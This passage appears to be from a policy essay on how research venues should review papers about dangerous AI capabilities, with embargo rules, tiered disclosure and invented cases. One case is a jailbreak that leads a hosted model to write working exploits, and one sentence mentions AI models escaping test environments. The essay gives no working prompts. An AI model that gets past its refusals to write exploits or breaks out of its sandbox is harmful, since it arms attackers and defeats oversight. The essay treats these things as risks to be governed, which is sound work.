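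- What is already public, including any preprint? The judge in the Boston case had to work this out in one morning.
- Which parts would an attacker need, and which of those will the authors hold back? In Boston the answer was one checksum.

The main weakness of this step is that a method can be online as a preprint before a panel discusses it. In Happe and Cito's survey of AI hacking papers, 68 percent of the preprints came with code or attack prompts, compared with 40 percent of the papers from the database of published work. The groups were small, so the gap could be due to chance.

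A venue still has some influence, because authors want to be accepted. It can require them to keep agreed parts offline as a condition of acceptance, much as USENIX requires them to release the harmless parts. It can also let authors consult the panel before they post anything, and give them a dated receipt for the result. Researchers often hurry to publish to get credit first, and Maple and colleagues list timestamped submissions as one way to protect credit without publishing the attack. Preprint archives could ask the same five questions. If the whole method is already online, the panel would do better to press the authors for advice to defenders than to reject the paper.

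### Choose people with no stake in the answer

For its 2027 conference, USENIX asks authors to name committee members who share an employer with them, have recently worked with them or fund their research. The listed conflicts don't cover a reviewer who works for the company whose product the paper attacks. Authors may not be able to add such a reviewer, because USENIX forbids "adversarial" conflicts. For a jailbreak paper, the chairs should exclude employees and recent contractors of the affected developer and of its competitors, who may want the paper published as much as the developer wants it rejected.

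The panel should still question the developer's engineers, because they know whether a fix is possible, but they don't need a vote. No neutral panel judged Amazon's report in June 2026. The judges were government officials, Anthropic and an expert whom Anthropic had chosen.

One common objection is that reviewers lack the expertise. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, although many of those were theoretical. It also drew on interviews with 24 security researchers, and concluded that the conferences' differing expectations may leave reviewers unsure which to apply. Reviewers who rarely see an ethics analysis get little practice in judging one.

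But a venue needs only a few people who can judge danger, and it can recruit them from elsewhere. A panel of three could consist of someone who has built similar attacks, someone who defends the kind of system at risk and a programme chair. For a biology paper, the chair would have to find the first two outside the venue's own field. One member should be on call during the conference, because Jeff Moss found that he could not weigh Cisco's legal claims while running Black Hat.

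### Three questions and a default answer

The panel should first assess how much capability the technique adds to the tools already available. If it adds hardly any, the panel can stop there. The comparison has to use hard tasks, which Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 shutdown did not use.

The venue can then ask whether a fix exists, who can apply it and by what date. Finally, it can ask who needs to know about the finding, and how much they need to know. Owners of Cisco routers needed to know that an attacker could take over their machines, but they did not need Lynn's code.

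Happe and Cito suggest that venues ask authors what concrete steps prevent harm and how much harm they accept, instead of asking who could be harmed. They also want authors to consider how better models would change the answer. Only nine of the 54 papers they examined mentioned future models, and only two of those noted that better models would also make misuse easier.

For harms other than hacking, the panel can consider the factors that Maple and colleagues used: how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, whether attackers lack knowledge or materials, and how skilled the likely attackers are.

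| Capability gain | Can someone fix it or protect the targets? | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Does not matter | Publish in full |
| Substantial | Yes, by a known date | Embargo until that date, then publish |
| Substantial | Only partly, or nobody knows when | Publish the results and withhold the working method |
| Could lead to mass deaths | No | Publish a narrowed claim, and give the full result to people who can act on it |

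These are starting points. A panel that departs from them should write down why, so that the next panel can treat a similar paper the same way.

### Between publishing everything and refusing

Authors can publish their results without the artifacts, but a good description may be enough to rebuild the attack. *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns public jailbreak papers into reusable tests, and its authors acknowledge that the system may also make the attacks easier to run in bulk. A panel can check whether a redacted paper leaves out the right parts by asking someone to try to rebuild the attack from it using a capable model.

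An embargo with a fixed end date suits a finding when somebody will use the time to fix the problem. Barnaby Jack and Dillon Beresford both postponed their talks without a set date. The venue should set the end date when it accepts the paper. Only the panel should be able to move that date, and only once, if the owner of the affected system shows real progress on a fix.

Under confidential review, a few people see the withheld material and report whether it supports the paper. This answers readers who suspect that the authors are hiding a weak result.

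The authors can also narrow the claim so that the paper asserts only what reviewers or readers can check. The panel can then reserve refusal for papers that would have no value without the dangerous method. Even when it refuses a paper, the panel should make sure that whoever can act on the finding has received it, because the authors still know the method and somebody else may find it.

### Three tiers of disclosure for NeurIPS

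In May 2026 four computer scientists at Oxford proposed a scheme that combines confidential review with narrowed claims, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). They begin by noting that researchers who report an ordinary benchmark score often release their code and data, but companies that declare a powerful model safe enough to release often withhold what an outsider would need to check that claim.

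They wrote the scheme mainly for such declarations of safety. It also covers papers that report any test of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, whatever the result. Researchers submitting a covered paper would list each safety claim and choose a tier for it.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
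|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | The full material to a confidential panel, and a public summary with reasons for each redaction | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and of why the other tiers do not work | Background only |

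A claim in the restricted tier can stay in the paper, but it can't be used as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. If a paper's main result depends on such a claim, NeurIPS should not accept it as an empirical safety paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim.

Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and how uncertain their results are. Leaving this out would limit what a paper could claim in any tier.

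In their invented example, a company says its training keeps a model from giving dangerous help with weapons. The main claim is based on 2,400 private prompts and goes to the confidential panel. The panel accepts it within its stated scope but notes, among other things, that the AI judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8 percent of a sample. A result on a public benchmark goes in the public tier. The 90 days without an incident after release are included only as background.

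The panel would have five to seven members from universities, national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators, with three-year terms. Members could not review work by anyone they had written a paper with in the past five years. An outside institution would hold the material, log every access and forbid local copies. The institution would know who the authors were, but the panel would not. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with the paper.

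Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours, or roughly six to twelve hours for each member, and would start with at most five papers a year. NeurIPS could introduce the list of claims and the tiers a year earlier, since neither needs secure facilities.

The rule about unchecked claims works less well for warnings. Weakening a company's claim that its model is safe, when nobody can check it, makes readers more careful, but weakening a researcher's warning that a model is dangerous may make them less careful. A venue that applies the rule to warnings should therefore make sure the full warning reaches the developer and the relevant authorities before narrowing what the paper asserts.

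Confidential review could also help companies hide embarrassing results behind a respectable label. Vishwarupe and colleagues let the panel overrule the authors' choice of tier and want each paper to carry a visible label such as "Restricted Claim". They argue that if a company cannot show the evidence even in confidence, readers have learned something about the claim. Their recusal rules cover ties to the organisation that submits the paper, so for an attack paper a venue would have to extend them to cover ties to the company under attack.

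They set no date on which controlled material becomes public, and a venue should add one. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists similarly called for organisations to tell an international body when their AI models break out of their test environments, and for the public to eventually learn of these incidents.

### When a company or government objects late

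The MBTA knew about the Boston talk for nine days and sued on the last weekday before it. A venue can make late lawsuits less effective by telling the affected company, when it accepts a paper, the publication date and a deadline for objections, for example 30 days before publication. A judge may then ask a company that waited why the matter is suddenly urgent. Early notice also gives a hostile company more time to go to court, so authors should be able to argue for shorter notice when the company has a record of suing researchers.

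If a demand still arrives in the last days, the panel member on call should ask the company to put these things in writing:

- the exact passages it objects to
- the harm it expects, and to whom
- what it has learned since the deadline
- the date on which its objection would end

If there is no new information, the talk should go ahead, and the speaker should offer to include the company's reply, as Dennis Giese did with Digilock's. If the new information concerns one detail, the speaker can leave that detail out, as Felix Wilhelm did with FireEye's architecture. If it changes the panel's view of the danger, the venue should postpone the talk to a named date. It could use an empty slot on the last day, like the one DEF CON found for Giese. The venue should announce who asked for any change, because the audience of Raphaël Rigo's cancelled talk learned almost nothing from the phrase "pending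 legal action".

A court order is different because the venue has to obey it. But the venue should have a lawyer check exactly what the order forbids. The Boston order, for example, did not ban the talk itself.

Governments may have reasons they can't publish. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The matter stayed private for months before the National Security Agency issued a public warning and specific guidelines.

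The request went to companies, but a conference could receive a similar request about a paper on the same mathematics. The organisers should ask which agency is asking, under what law, when it will review the matter and what it will tell the people at risk. A commitment to warn defenders by a fixed date would be a good reason to wait. If the agency gives no reason or date and the request has no legal force, the organisers should answer it as they would a company's request.

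Staff of a national AI safety institute work for a government, so they have a conflict of interest when a panel is weighing that government's demand. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5. Its staff should not sit on a panel that is weighing a demand from the US government.

### Legal help for speakers and venues

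A speaker is in a much better position with a lawyer before a legal threat arrives. According to Dark Reading's *Black Hat Partners with the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, EFF has advised researchers at Black Hat since 2008. In August 2026, EFF (2026) invited anyone with legal concerns about a talk at Black Hat, DEF CON or BSidesLV to write to it, and it takes such requests all year. EFF usually has at least a couple of weeks to advise a speaker, so the best time to write is when the conference accepts the talk.

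Researchers who can't afford a lawyer can apply to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a US non-profit whose president is Kurt Opsahl, one of Giese's lawyers. The fund pays for a lawyer of the researcher's choice and can suggest one (Ellis, 2026, *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board*). Applicants must show financial need, and their research must have aimed to find and safely disclose vulnerabilities. The board votes on each grant.

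A company can also promise in advance not to pursue researchers who follow its rules, which is called a safe harbor. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith testing of AI systems, but it helps only if the company being tested adopts it. CyberScoop reported that the US Justice Department has a policy of not bringing criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing.

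Organisers need legal help too. Cisco sued Black Hat along with Lynn, and the English court order in the Volkswagen case covered anyone who helped the authors. The defence fund is for researchers, so a venue should find its own lawyer before it announces its programme and tell speakers whether that lawyer can also advise them.

### A jailbreak of one hosted model

This submission and the two after it are invented. On 1 January 2027 a university team finds that a series of innocent-looking coding requests makes a company's hosted model write working exploits. The team tells the company that day and submits a paper to USENIX on 26 January. The method has failed on models from four other companies.

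The panel asks the team to test the jailbroken model on ten recently discovered flaws. It exploits six, while the best freely available alternative exploits two. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in six, so this is far from proof, but the panel considers it enough to treat the capability gain as substantial. The company can fix the problem centrally, and Anthropic took less than three weeks to do so for Fable 5.

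The panel accepts the paper with an embargo until the conference opens on 11 August, 222 days after the report. The team will publish its explanation, its success rates and a few prompts that the company's new filter blocks. It will withhold the more dangerous part, the program that searches for new prompts, but let reviewers test it in confidence.

In July the company asks for six more months because its filter is blocking too many harmless requests. The panel refuses because the filter works, and the company can decide for itself how much to inconvenience customers. If the company had shown that the prompts due for publication still got past the filter, the panel would have removed them and kept the date.

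### Hacking skill in an open-weight model

Another team trained an open-weight model further and gave it a set of tools, which raised the number of hacking tasks it completes from 14 to 52 out of 100, for less than $1,000. Hosted models do better, but their developers can block requests and suspend accounts, so the method mostly helps people those companies would turn away.

Nobody can fix the model, because thousands of people already have copies. But during the tests it found several previously unknown flaws in real programs, which the maintainers can fix. The model's developer also needs to know about the findings before it releases a successor, and so do the people who defend likely targets.

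The panel lets the team publish the scores, the rough cost and advice for defenders, but holds back the training recipe, the data and the tuned model. An outside evaluator repeats the result on an isolated computer. The team names the flaws only after patches are out. The panel reviews its decision every six months and will release the recipe when freely available models do about as well without it.

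A member of the panel objects that this is too lenient, because one harmful release cannot be undone, while the panel can always publish later. This is a strong objection, but it supports waiting only if waiting prevents harm. If there is a chance *q* that somebody else will publish an equivalent method within six months, withholding the recipe prevents at most a share 1 − *q* of the harm it would have done after those six months, or a fifth if *q* is 80 percent. Waiting also keeps the recipe from defenders who could have used it to test their own systems.

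The panel can only guess at *q*, but it is probably high for a recipe this cheap. That is a reason to keep the reviews frequent and to publish the score now, even though other teams will learn from the score that the method exists.

### A biology test with a worrying result

The third paper reports that a hosted model correctly answered 42 of 60 private questions (70 percent) about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, while specialists averaged 61 percent. The authors write in the abstract that the model "outperforms virologists" and puts biological weapons within reach of amateurs.

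With 60 questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the model's true score could be below the specialists' average. The test also included no amateurs and no laboratory work. If a lack of materials and practical skill is what holds attackers back, good answers may not help them much. The panel accepts the paper on condition that the authors claim only that the model did about as well as specialists on this test, and say that they did not measure whether it would help a beginner.

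The questions cannot go online, because a list of the right problems to solve is a kind of guide. They belong in the controlled tier, with a reviewer who knows the biology. The developer and the government's biosecurity staff get the full result immediately, without waiting for better statistics.

Most of this has a good precedent. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins such as ricin to evade the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked in confidence with those companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to develop better screening, and delayed publication until the new screening was in wide use. *The Paraphrase Project* dates their first technical report to October 2023 and their paper in *Science* to October 2025. According to *Artificial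 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the revised screening detected the altered proteins substantially better.

*Science* also agreed to let the authors restrict their data and code. Researchers who want them apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and state their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of experts decides, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The material falls into several levels of risk, and IBBIS can release it when the risk subsides. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a similar plan by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for biological AI tools, with tighter access to riskier tools.

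Microsoft could repair its software and wait until companies had installed the repair. In the case of the invented paper, the developer of the hosted model can add a filter, but no filter is complete, and open-weight models may soon answer the same questions. So the panel sets no embargo beyond the few weeks the developer needs, and relies on keeping the questions private.

Somebody will have to answer requests for those questions for years, but conference committees change every year. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run its programme permanently, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. A conference that promises controlled access should find a similar host before it accepts the paper.
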